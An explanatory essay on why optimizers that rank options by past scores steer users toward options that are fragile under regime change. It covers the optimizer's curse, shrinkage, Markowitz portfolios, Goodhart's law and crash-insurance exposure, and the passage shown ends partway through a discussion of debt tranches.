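# Why optimizers concentrate users on the options most fragile under regime change

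## What makes an option fragile, and what does a planner see of it?

An optimizer searches a set of options for the one with the best score. Navigation apps do this with roads and pension funds do it with investments. They base the scores largely on past data, such as trips already driven and returns already earned. This works as long as the future resembles the past. Statisticians, financial economists and engineers have each studied cases where it does not, and where the top-ranked option may deteriorate more than those ranked below it. The problem is more serious when a single system ranks options for many people, because they may all get the same answer and be harmed at the same time.

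A planner here is any system, AI or not, that ranks options, such as routes or savings accounts, and chooses or recommends one for its users. An option's past score is the value that the planner estimates for it from data gathered before the decision. Google Maps is one example. *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) explains that the service predicts traffic by combining live readings with a database of past speeds, such as 65 miles an hour in the early morning and 15 to 20 in the late afternoon on one Californian freeway. According to Google's developer documentation, predictions rely more on historical data for roads with few live signals.

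### A tunnel and a surface road

A commuter has two ways to work. The tunnel route takes 30 minutes when the tunnel is open and 90 when it is shut. The surface road always takes 40. If the tunnel closes on a share *p* of days, the tunnel route averages 30 + 60*p* minutes, which is less than 40 when *p* is below one in six. A planner that minimizes average travel time should therefore recommend the tunnel even if it closes one day in seven.

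Exposure is how much an option's value moves when a given condition changes. Each extra percentage point of closure risk adds 0.6 minutes to the tunnel's average and nothing to the surface road's. A variable-rate mortgage is exposed to interest rates in the same way, and a fixed-rate one is not.

A regime is a period in which the probabilities of outcomes stay roughly the same, such as a school term on a suburban road. A regime change is a lasting change in those probabilities, such as when a large employer leaves town and morning traffic falls permanently. An option's fragility is how much more it loses under a regime change than the alternatives do. Suppose the tunnel goes from almost never closing to closing every other day. Its average travel time rises from 30 minutes to 60 while the surface road's stays at 40, so the tunnel's fragility to that change is 30 minutes.

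Under this definition, an option is always fragile to a particular change. If landslips began to block the surface road, the tunnel would be the sturdy choice. A fragile option can also still be the right one. If the tunnel's closure rate rose from zero to 10%, its average trip would take six minutes longer but would still be four minutes faster than the surface road.

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, define fragility differently, as how fast an object's expected losses beyond a chosen threshold grow as the bad side of its distribution widens. Their definition doesn't compare the object with alternatives, so a coffee cup can be fragile on its own. Choosing among options requires that comparison, but their account shows something the tunnel arithmetic hides, which is that harm to a fragile thing grows faster than the size of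 the blow. One blow of size *nz* does more harm than *n* blows of size *z*. The earth has close to 8,000 micro-earthquakes a day, and they damage nothing. A house that has stood through millions of them has a perfect record, but that record is almost no evidence of whether it would survive a magnitude 6 earthquake.

Finally, user concentration is the degree to which a planner sends users to the same few options. If 1,000 commuters all take the tunnel, their total travel time on a day it closes is 50,000 minutes longer than if they had all taken the surface road. If only half take the tunnel, the total is 25,000 minutes longer. As long as crowding doesn't affect the roads themselves, each tunnel user's expected travel time is the same in both cases, but concentration increases the total time lost on a day the tunnel closes. Taleb and Douady give the example of a population that faces a hidden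 risk of famine because it lives on a single crop.

### What a hundred clear days establish

Suppose the planner has 100 days of data on the tunnel, and it never closed in that time. The past scores are 30 and 40 minutes, so the planner sends everyone through the tunnel. How strong is the evidence for that decision?

A closure that has not happened yet can still have a sizeable probability. Surgeons face the same problem when they report an operation with no deaths so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that after *n* cases without an event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. At that limit, a record with no events would have only about a 5% chance of occurring. For example, if each day independently has a probability *p* of closure,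 the chance of 100 days without one is (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%.

At a 3% closure rate, the tunnel averages 31.8 minutes, well under 40. If it closed one day in six, the chance of 100 days without a closure would be about one in 80 million. So the planner is right by a wide margin if nothing changes.

The 3% is an upper limit and should not be used as the estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that a decision like this needs the mean of the full probability distribution for the unknown rate, which combines the data with what was known beforehand. If every closure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the mean after 100 clear days is 1/102, just under 1%, and the tunnel's expected time is 30.6 minutes. The starting assumption matters a good deal when the data contain no events.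 In their medical example, 167 patients had received a new contrast agent without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the risk, while a starting distribution built around the older agent's known risk of 0.15% gives a mean of 0.022%. A planner who knows how often other tunnels close should use that knowledge in the same way, which could raise or lower the estimate.

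The 3% limit applies to tomorrow only if the closure rate was the same on each of the 100 days and will be the same tomorrow. *An Online Non-Stationary Simulation Optimization Approach Based on Regime Switching* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about a model's inputs, which typically shrinks as data accumulate, from uncertainty about which regime comes next, which persists. A thousand days without a closure would lower the limit to 0.3%, but they would not show what would happen if the tunnel's condition changed the day after.

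A planner could apply the rule of three to the regime changes themselves. After a hundred days without a lasting change, the chance of one could still be as high as 3% a day, which would bring a new regime in about a month on average. This bound offers little reassurance, and it also assumes that changes arrive at a fixed rate.

*Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) distinguishes between the distribution *P* that produced the data and the distribution *Q* that the decision will face. For example, if a shop orders stock to fit past demand and demand has since risen, it will order too little, however well it solved the ordering problem for *P*. In the tunnel case, the closure rate is somewhere below 3% under *P* and may be 50% under *Q*.

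A planner can respond by forgetting old data faster, as Google did in 2020 when lockdowns cut worldwide traffic by up to half. According to Lau, engineers changed the models to prioritize patterns from the last two to four weeks. But keeping less data weakens the evidence about rare events. The tunnel beats the surface road only if its closure rate is below one in six. To establish that with 95% confidence, the planner needs 17 days without a closure, because after 14 the upper limit on the closure rate is still about 19%.

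### A rare closure or a new regime

On day 101 the tunnel is shut. This may be one of the rare closures expected under the old rate, or the first day of a regime in which closures are common. The planner should move everyone if the regime has changed and do nothing otherwise.

Macroeconomists have the same disagreement about recessions. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, describes one view in which a recession is only a string of unusually bad shocks in an economy that works as it always did, and another in which different forces take over for a time. The simplest model of the second view has two states, each with its own average growth rate and a fixed chance of switching to the other. A forecaster can't observe the state directly, but can use Bayes' rule to work out from growth figures how likely each state is. In the quarters that the official US dating committee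 labelled as expansions, growth averaged 4.5% a year, and 95% of those quarters were followed by another expansion quarter, so an expansion lasts about 20 quarters on average. This persistence distinguishes a regime from a one-off shock. *Regime Changes and Financial Markets* reports that financial markets also often change their behaviour abruptly, and that the new behaviour then tends to last for several periods.

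The same model works for the tunnel. Suppose it closes on 1% of days in the good regime and 50% in the bad one. The bad regime has a 0.1% chance of starting on any day, and it lasts once begun. After 100 clear days, the probability that the bad regime has begun is about 9% after one closure, 84% after two in a row, and over 99% after three. These numbers are favorable to the planner, because they assume that the two closure rates are far apart and that the planner knows both in advance. On the morning before the first closure, the forecast risk was 1.1% and the tunnel was the right choice for that day's trip. The chance of a regime change matters much more for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as where to buy a house.

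The difficulty is greater with real data. Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, note that recurring anomalies can look like the start of a new normal pattern, and that during a transition the data mix features of the old pattern and the new. Changes in the distribution behind the data, which machine learning calls "concept drift", also come at different speeds. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, where one distribution replaces another at once, from gradual drift, where the two alternate for a while, and incremental drift, where a single distribution changes slowly. A roof collapse would be abrupt, while an ageing lining that needs a few more repair days every year is incremental, and there is no particular day on which a planner could have noticed the change.

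US rainfall standards are now undergoing this last kind of adjustment. Engineers size drains and culverts using estimates of how often extreme rain falls, and for decades those estimates assumed that the frequencies do not change much over time. Atlas 15, the next edition from the US weather agency NOAA, drops that assumption. The old tables already allowed for very heavy storms, and the new ones also allow the probability of those storms to change in the future.

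A single event can be both a shock and a regime change. On 10 August 2023 a freight train derailed in the Gotthard Base Tunnel, the fast rail link under the Swiss Alps. Railway Gazette reports that the operator, SBB, had passenger trains running over the old mountain route within an hour. At that point the derailment was a shock, an event that damages some options far more than others. But crews had to renew around seven kilometres of track, and the tunnel did not fully reopen until 2 September 2024, according to Vogler's notice to SBB passengers, *Gotthard Base Tunnel*. Most passenger trains took the detour for almost thirteen months, and the trip to Ticino became an hour faster when the tunnel fully reopened. For that year, anyone who had chosen a home or a job based on the fast timetable lived in a different regime.

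The Strait of Hormuz is a larger but less tidy case. According to Bousso's *Post-War Gulf Faces Push for Alternative Export Routes* (2026), experts had long treated an Iranian blockade as something that would never happen. They relied partly on the clean record, but they also reasoned that a blockade would take a massive military effort and that Iran would not want to choke off its own exports. Iran did it with cheap drones, small vessels and mines, and kept exporting its own oil until the US Navy intervened. The blockade stranded a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. According to Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), tracked tanker traffic in the week to 11 October was 99% below its earlier average, although many ships sail with their transponders off, and one estimate put crude exports through the strait only about 40% down. Bousso expects the risk of further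 closures to persist even after a peace deal. If so, reopening the strait will not restore the old regime, because the probability of closure will remain higher than people had assumed before the blockade.

### Four reasons the chosen route may fail

The planner's favourite can let its users down for four separate reasons.

An option may have scored well by luck. If ten tunnels each close independently on 2% of days, any one of them has a 13% chance of no closures over 100 days, and the chance that at least one has none is about three in four. A planner that picks a tunnel with a clean record will predict no closures, but the tunnel will still close on 2% of days. Conditions haven't changed, and the tunnel is no more fragile than the other nine. Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimizer's curse.

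Alternatively, the option may have scored well because of its exposure. The tunnel is fast because it runs straight under the hill, which is also why one fire can close it. Mexican savings accounts are a clearer example. For more than twenty years Mexico kept the peso fixed to the dollar, and peso deposits paid much more interest than dollar deposits. Any ranking by past return would have put the peso account first. Milton Friedman interpreted the extra interest as reflecting the risk of a devaluation that had not happened yet, and in 1976 the peso fell by 46%. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that economists now speak of a "peso problem" when prices reflect a possible outcome so different from present conditions that markets look flawed even if they are not.

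A third reason is that an operator may have protected an option only against the kinds of failure it has already had. Suppose the tunnel flooded years ago and the operator installed pumps, but it has never had a fire and so has no smoke fans. The hundred clear days are partly due to the pumps, and they don't show how the tunnel would fare in a fire. Taleb and Douady make a related observation about bridges, nuclear plants and bank balance sheets: a system that engineers have hardened up to a set level of stress, and that collapses above it, is especially fragile to mistakes about how large the stress can get.

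The planner also collected its travel times while drivers were spread over both roads, and its own recommendation changes that by concentrating them in the tunnel. A full tunnel has more breakdowns, and anyone who wants to do harm gains more by blocking it. When it closes, the surface road may no longer take 40 minutes, because everyone arrives there at once. No amount of data from before the recommendation could have included these effects. Cheng and colleagues list this as a distinct type of shift, in which the collective behaviour of interacting agents generates the distribution.

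The tunnel example shows that optimization does not always favor the fragile option. If the city rebuilt the surface road so that it took 25 minutes, the same planner would send everyone along that road, which has no exposure to closures. And if the tunnel had closed on 20 of the 100 days, the planner would have avoided it, because those closures would have raised its recorded average to 42 minutes.

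The claim to test is that optimization selects fragile options only where the options that did best in the record are also the ones the coming change will hurt most. There is a direct reason to expect this overlap when options scored well because of their exposure, and there may be one when protection built only against past trouble raised their scores, but there is none when they scored well by luck. Crowding is harder to account for because the exposure can be absent from the record and appear only after the planner has chosen.

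## Why does the best-looking option disappoint even when nothing changes?

An option that scored well by luck will disappoint its users even without a regime change. Past scores contain errors, so a planner that picks the option with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it arises even if every score is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. They were writing for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each option a client has and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

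### The proof

Suppose that higher scores are better. Call the option with the highest score the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. They may or may not be the same option. The winner's score is at least as high as the best option's score, and its true value is at most as high. It follows that

winner's score − winner's true value ≥ best option's score − best option's true value.

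The right-hand side averages zero because the errors don't affect which option is truly best, so that option's score is unbiased. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or more, so the winner's expected true value is at most its expected score. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the argument in this form. The argument doesn't require the errors to be independent, equally large or normally distributed. If one option is so far ahead that the planner always picks it, the expected disappointment is zero.

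### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options that are all worth exactly zero. The planner's estimate of each option's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. If three roads all take 40 minutes and the planner's estimates have the same kind of error, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the road that looks fastest will have an estimate of 38.3 minutes on average but will take 40.

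With more options, the top score is more likely to contain an extreme error. The expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. A navigation app that compared ten of these 40-minute roads would estimate about 37 minutes for the one it picked.

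Equal options are an extreme case, because their scores differ only through their errors. Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values evenly and varied the gap between them. The disappointments they published for this case were much too low because of a mistake in their simulation. They issued a correction in 2007 after a reader, Tim Nieman, pointed it out.

| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations of the error | Expected disappointment as published in 2006 | Corrected figure | Chance of picking the best option |
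|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction makes the curse much more persistent. When the gap is one standard deviation, the planner picks the best option almost three times in four, but should still expect the result to fall short of its estimate by about half a standard deviation.

This disappointment can occur even when no better option was available. It is largest in the first row of the table, where the three options are equally good. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) points out that the optimizer's decisions may be fine, and that the mistake is to believe the value attached to them. The mistake matters when someone uses that value for a further decision, such as whether to build a project at all or when to leave for the airport.

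Errors that all the options share don't create this bias. If several plans for developing an oil field rest on the same overestimate of how much oil is in the ground, all the plans look too good, but none gains an advantage over the others. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose scores are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The winner's score is too high 75% of the time when the errors are independent, but only half the time when they are identical, which eliminates the bias.

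Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the same oil lease, the highest bid tends to come from the company that most overestimated the oil. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives figures from a review of the subject. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some of the profit that theory predicted. This fits the idea that the curse grows with the number of options, but it isn't a clean test, because bidders can protect themselves by bidding less than they think the prize is worth.

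### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the planner knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of the options are normally distributed around a mean *m* with variance *T*, and each score adds an error with variance *E*. Bayes' rule then gives

revised score = *m* + [*T* / (*T* + *E*)] × (score − *m*).

The planner should keep only a fraction of each score's distance from the mean, equal to the share of the total variance in scores that comes from real differences between options. If half the variance is error, each score should move halfway back to the mean. Suppose the true travel times of a city's roads average 40 minutes with a standard deviation of 4, and the planner's estimates have a standard error of 4. The planner should then revise an estimate of 34 minutes to 37.

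The revised score is the expected true value given all the scores. Those scores already determine which option ranks highest, so choosing that option adds no further bias, provided the prior is right.

If all the scores are equally noisy, the ranking stays the same, because the formula applies the same fraction and the same mean to every option. The commuter takes the same road but leaves three minutes earlier. If some scores are noisier than others, the top option can change. Suppose a second road has an estimate of 35 minutes with a standard error of only 1. Its fraction is 16/17, so its revised estimate is 35.3 minutes, and it now ranks ahead of the road that had looked a minute faster.

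A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first has a reliable label of 50. The label on each of the other nine is the true number of coins plus the roll of one 20-sided die minus the roll of another. These nine labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine boxes contain 45 coins, so someone who picks the one marked 60 gets five fewer coins than if they had picked the first.

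Shrinkage correctly ranks the reliable 50 above the box marked 60, though narrowly. The nine noisy labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves about 5, or 7% of the total, for real differences between the boxes. Shrinkage therefore keeps only 7% of the gap between the box marked 60 and the mean, which lowers the box's value to about 49.4.

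In this example the prior came from the labels, which is possible when there are many similar options. It is much harder with only a few, and Ben-Haim objects that the planner may have no good source for the probability distributions the remedy requires. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) warns that a prior that is too wide leaves some of the bias in place. If the planner thinks options differ far more than they do, the fraction in the formula is close to one and the scores hardly move.

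Removing the bias from a winner's estimate is expected to increase the estimate's variance, according to *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomized experiments. The added variance is worth accepting if the aim is to forecast how the winner will perform, but it makes establishing whether the winner beats the existing default harder.

### Portfolios as error maximizers

Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in portfolio choice. Harry Markowitz's mean-variance method, from 1952, uses estimates of assets' average returns, volatilities and correlations to compute how much of each to hold for the best trade-off between return and risk. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the method's main defect is that it tends to maximize the effects of errors in these estimates, and that without constraints it can do worse than holding equal amounts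 of every asset. He still thought it better than many ad hoc methods, provided investors adjusted the inputs and imposed sensible constraints.

A two-asset example from DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's 2006 draft, *1/N*, shows how a small estimation error can produce extreme portfolio weights. Both assets return 8% a year on average with a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The investor should hold half of each, but mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%. When volatilities are equal, the method makes each weight proportional to the asset's own return minus the correlation times the other's return. That gives 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 for the first asset and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91 for the second. Scaling these to add up to 100% gives weights of 635% and −535%, where a negative weight means borrowing the asset and selling it. The investor expects a return of 14.4% but will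 get 8% on average, with a volatility of 26% instead of 20%.

This error can cause harm as well as disappointment when an optimizer also chooses how much to bet, because it can take on a great deal of risk to exploit a difference that doesn't exist. A planner that only picks one of several equally good roads loses nothing by the same error.

Optimized portfolios can also look safer than they are. *High-Dimensionality Effects in the Markowitz Problem and Other Quadratic Programs* (El Karoui, 2010) showed that when an investor estimates covariances from *n* normally distributed observations of *p* assets, the optimized portfolio's estimated variance is roughly 1 − *p*/*n* times its true variance. With 100 assets and 250 days of data, the estimate is about 60% of the true variance. The understatement is worse when returns have heavier tails.

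*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimizing models with the "1/N" rule, which puts an equal share of wealth in each of *N* assets, on seven datasets of monthly returns. Each month, each model estimated its inputs from the previous 120 months and chose a portfolio for the next month. None of the 14 consistently beat equal weights on risk-adjusted return or on the amount of trading required.

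The 2006 draft mainly uses the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. In a dataset of US industry sectors, the mean-variance portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when fitted to the whole period with hindsight, compared with 0.19 for equal weights. When the mean-variance model could use only past data, its ratio fell to 0.08. In a dataset of national stock indices, its ratio fell from 0.21 to −0.07, compared with 0.13 for equal weights. Some of the mean-variance weights ran to tens of thousands of percent, both positive and negative.

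DeMiguel and colleagues also worked out how much data optimization needs. If the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the average returns from *M* months of data, equal weights do better on average when

*S*² − *s*² < *N*/*M*,

where *S* is the true Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and *s* is that of equal weights. The left-hand side is what perfect optimization would gain, and the right-hand side is the price of estimation error. For example, if the monthly ratios are 0.15 and 0.12, a portfolio of 25 assets needs about 3,100 months of data. With covariances unknown as well and inputs based on US stocks, DeMiguel and colleagues put the requirement at around 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50.

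Equal weights also give up less than one might expect. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) shows that they are exactly the minimum-variance portfolio when each asset's covariances with all the assets in the set, itself included, add up to the same total. Many real datasets come close to this. An investor can also mix equal weights with an optimized rule, which amounts to shrinking the portfolio instead of the scores. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) cites a 2011 result by Tu and Zhou that the best such mixture can beat both.

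### Is the optimizer at fault, or its data?

Defenders of optimization blame its disappointing results on poor inputs. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) argues that equally weighted portfolios appear to beat optimized ones only because researchers estimate expected returns from short rolling samples, which often produce implausible numbers. With estimates from longer samples, the paper found that optimized portfolios usually performed better. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from mean-variance optimization.

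These replies are compatible with the original result, because DeMiguel and colleagues also blamed estimation error, especially in expected returns. In their 2006 tests, the best Sharpe ratios came from portfolios that ignored expected returns, minimized variance and limited extreme positions. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (Fonseca, 2026) calls it a central finding of this literature that errors in expected returns do far more damage than errors in covariances. Using an optimizer with poor inputs is still a bad idea, and the dispute is mostly about how good an investor's inputs are likely to be.

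*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the 2009 study with data up to 2023. Again, no rule beat equal weights in every dataset. But the optimizing rules had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights in 19 of 72 comparisons, up from 5 in the original study, which Gelmini and Uberti attribute to more volatile markets. At the 10% significance level they used, luck alone would produce about seven. The results are some evidence that optimization can help, but different rules won in different datasets. An investor who now adopts whichever rule did best in these tests is choosing partly on luck, and should expect the rule to do less well in future.

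### What the correction cannot fix

More data reduces noise in the estimates as long as the quantities being estimated don't change. But 3,000 months is 250 years, and nobody would expect the average returns on 25 assets to stay the same for that long. Gelmini and Uberti found that optimizing rules did better when they used all the available history instead of the last ten years. They also warn that this gives very old observations, which may not reflect current conditions, as much weight as recent ones.

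The optimizer's curse concerns errors in estimating a fixed true value, and shrinkage corrects only those errors. In the tunnel example, using a prior added 0.6 minutes to the estimated trip, while a jump in the closure rate to 50% would add 30. An option that looks best by chance is no more fragile than the others, so selection on noise can explain why a planner's estimates are too optimistic, but not why a regime change would do more harm to the option it picks.

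Shrinkage may even make things worse for a planner with many users, by concentrating them on the same options. It favours options with precise scores, and a navigation service has the most precise scores for the roads its users already drive. The service will therefore choose a busy road over a quiet one that looks slightly faster. This is the right choice for each driver in the current regime, but it means that more drivers are on the same road when the regime ends.

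The correction is also smallest for options with the longest records, because the error variance falls as data accumulate and the fraction in the formula approaches one. With more than twenty years of data on Mexican peso deposits, shrinkage would have barely reduced their lead over dollar deposits, because savers really had earned the extra interest.

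## When does a high past score go with exposure to a shock?

The extra interest on peso deposits compensated depositors for their exposure to a devaluation. A planner that ranks options by past performance will tend to favor such exposure whenever past conditions rewarded it. The harm depends on how far conditions then change.

### Quality and exposure

Consider an adviser that recommends sites to people who want to open a café. Some sites do well because they are pleasant and easy to reach. Others do well because offices surround them, so their trade depends on how many people come in to work. Let *q* be a site's lasting quality, *b* its exposure to office attendance, and *f* the level of attendance, where zero is the long-run norm. If attendance was *f*₀ in the past and will be *f*₁ in the future, then

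past score *V* = *q* + *b f*₀

future value *U* = *q* + *b f*₁.

This simple illustrative model assumes that *q* and *b* are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, so the average site is at zero on both, and about two-thirds of sites fall between −1 and 1 on each. A site with a negative *b*, perhaps in a suburb, does better when people stay at home. The past scores contain no noise, so the optimizer's curse does not arise.

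A high score is evidence of both high quality and high exposure. For a site with score *V*, the expected exposure is

[cov(*b*, *V*) / var(*V*)] × *V* = [*f*₀ / (1 + *f*₀²)] × *V*,

and the expected quality is *V* / (1 + *f*₀²). If offices were busy, with *f*₀ = 1, quality and exposure each account for half the score. Among 100 sites the highest score averages 3.55, so the adviser's top site has an expected quality of 1.77 and an expected exposure of 1.77.

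| Sites compared | Winner's past score | Future value if *f*₁ = 0 | if *f*₁ = −1 | if *f*₁ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0 | −1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0 | −1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0 | −2.29 |

A site picked at random has an expected value of zero in every regime. The winner is fragile because any fall in attendance lowers its expected value but not that of a random site. But if attendance only returns to normal, the winner keeps half its lead. In general, its expected future value is (1 + *f*₀*f*₁) / (1 + *f*₀²) times its past score, which is negative only if *f*₀*f*₁ is below −1. With *f*₀ = 1, users would do better with a random site only if attendance fell further below the norm than it used to be above it.

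A wider search makes both gains and losses larger. An adviser that compares 1,000 sites instead of 10 doubles the value its users get when *f*₁ = 0 and doubles their loss when *f*₁ = −2.

Research on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes for it, explains why the direction can flip. The gap between a site's score and its future value is *b*(*f*₀ − *f*₁). If attendance returns to normal, the gap is *b* and the future value is *q*, and the two are independent. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper on AI training, proves that when the gap is independent of the goal and rarely takes extreme values, harder selection keeps improving the true outcome. But if *f*₁ = −2, the gap is 3*b* and the future value is *q* − 2*b*, so the sites the score overrates most tend to have the lowest future value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025)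 drops the independence assumption and also finds that the relationship between the goal and the gap matters.

Extreme exposures make the problem worse. Suppose 95 of the 100 sites have no exposure, and the other five, next to a huge office complex, have an exposure of 5. While the offices are busy, one of those five will almost certainly score highest. Its expected quality is only 1.16, compared with about 2.5 for the best of the other 95. Even if attendance only returns to normal, users are worse off than they could have been, and if *f*₁ = −2, their site is worth −8.8. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when extreme gaps between a measure and its goal are common enough, the two can become negatively correlated. In that case, safely selecting the top 1% may require an overall correlation as high as 0.99995.

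### A fund that sold crash insurance

The café sites gained from their exposure because offices happened to be busy. In finance, exposure often brings a steady reward in quiet times because other people pay to get rid of it. For example, a company that insures houses against earthquakes makes money every year until one happens.

*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) illustrates this with an invented hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners. The fund sells put options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A put pays its holder if the index falls below a set level, the strike price, so the seller is in effect insuring the holder against a crash. Each month the fund sells puts that expire within three months and have strike prices about 7% below the index. Lo calculated the fund's results from actual market prices between January 1992 and December 1999, assuming it started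 with $10 million.

The fund returned 2,721% over the eight years, while the index returned 367%. It lost money in 6 of the 96 months, compared with 36 for the index. Its annual Sharpe ratio was 1.94, about twice the index's 0.98.

The record even includes the crisis of August and September 1998, when Russia's default shook markets. The fund lost 18.3% in August and 16.2% in September, almost a third of its value in total. The index lost about 14%. The fund then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November, and finished the year up 87.3%. A planner could easily conclude that it had survived a severe test.

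We can roughly estimate from Lo's list of trades what the fund would have lost in a bigger fall. In its first trade, the fund sold 2,300 contracts at $4.625 with a strike price of 360, when the index stood at 387. Each contract covers 100 times the index, so the fund collected about $1.06 million, the most it could earn. If the index had fallen 20% by the March expiry date, the fund would have owed about $11.6 million and lost all its capital. The index had fallen by about that much in a single day in October 1987, just over four years before the record begins.

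Selling this insurance can still be a reasonable business. Lo points out that catastrophe reinsurers, which insure other insurers against disasters, take on the same kind of risk, but they know what they could lose and set aside capital for it. A planner that treats the premiums as evidence of skill will recommend putting too much money in the fund.

Past returns may not reveal that two funds share an exposure. Lo considers funds that are unrelated except for a rare event that hits both. Suppose the event has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring in any period, and its effect has ten times the variance of each fund's ordinary fluctuations. Lo's formulas then give a correlation between the funds of about 1% over the whole history but 91% when the event occurs. A planner that splits its users between the two funds to avoid concentrating them would still expose them all to the same event.

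Exposure can also be larger in bad times than in good ones, which the café model doesn't allow for. Lo estimated that between January 1996 and November 1999, an index of emerging-market stock funds rose 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500 and fell 1.49% for each 1% drop. A planner with data only from rising markets would have thought these funds were barely exposed to the market.

### What a high Sharpe ratio rewards

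The put-selling fund has a high Sharpe ratio because it sells crash insurance. Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch studied which strategies maximize this ratio, and a small example shows why selling crash insurance produces a high one. Suppose the coming year will be a crash, an ordinary year or a boom, and that the interest rate is zero. A crash has only a 5% chance of happening, but investors will pay 15 cents for a promise of one dollar in a crash because that is when they will most need the money.

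| | Crash | Ordinary year | Boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Price of a promise of $1 | $0.15 | $0.70 | $0.15 |
| Price divided by probability | 3.00 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Return on the stock market | −40% | 3% | 26% |
| Return on the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio | −40% | 6.3% | 10.4% |

Let *m* be the price divided by the probability. A portfolio that pays *x* costs the average of *m* × *x*, and *m* averages one. The expected profit is therefore −cov(*m*, *x*), which is at most the standard deviation of *m* times that of *x*, so no portfolio's Sharpe ratio can exceed the standard deviation of *m*, which is 0.46 in this example. A portfolio reaches that limit only if its payoff falls in a straight line as *m* rises. Such a portfolio does worst in a crash, where *m* is highest, and its payoffs in the other two cases are close together.

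The last row of the table shows this portfolio, scaled to lose 40% in a crash, as the stock market does. It gives up most of the gains of a boom for a better return in ordinary years. Its long-run Sharpe ratio is 0.46, only slightly better than the market's 0.39. But there is a 60% chance that a ten-year record contains no crash, and in such a record the portfolio's ratio would be about 4.3 and the market's about 0.84. From such a record, the planner would think the portfolio five times as good as the market.

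This error can occur without a regime change. A crash has a 5% chance of happening every year, and the planner's record happens to contain none. If crashes became more common, users in the top-ranked portfolio would lose as much in each one as users who held the market, and they would have smaller gains from booms to offset the losses.

### Safe bonds that fail only in a slump

Credit ratings can hide the same exposure, because they measure how likely a bond is to default, or how much it is expected to lose, but not whether the losses would come in a crash. Take two bonds that each promise one dollar and have a 5% chance of paying nothing. The first defaults for reasons unrelated to the economy, and the second defaults only in the crash from the table above. At the table's prices, the first is worth 95 cents and the second 85 cents. They deserve the same rating, but the first yields 5.3%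 and the second 17.6%. A planner that ranks equally rated bonds by yield will recommend the second, which defaults in a crash.

Coval, Jurek and Stafford argued in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (2009) that many complex debt securities were of this second type. Banks created them by pooling loans or bonds and selling claims on the pool, called tranches, that were ranked by priority. The junior tranches take the first losses, and the senior ones lose money only after the junior ones are wiped out. In a large pool, the bad luck of individual borrowers averages out, so the senior tranches are safe unless a great many borrowers default together, which tends to happen only in a severe downturn.

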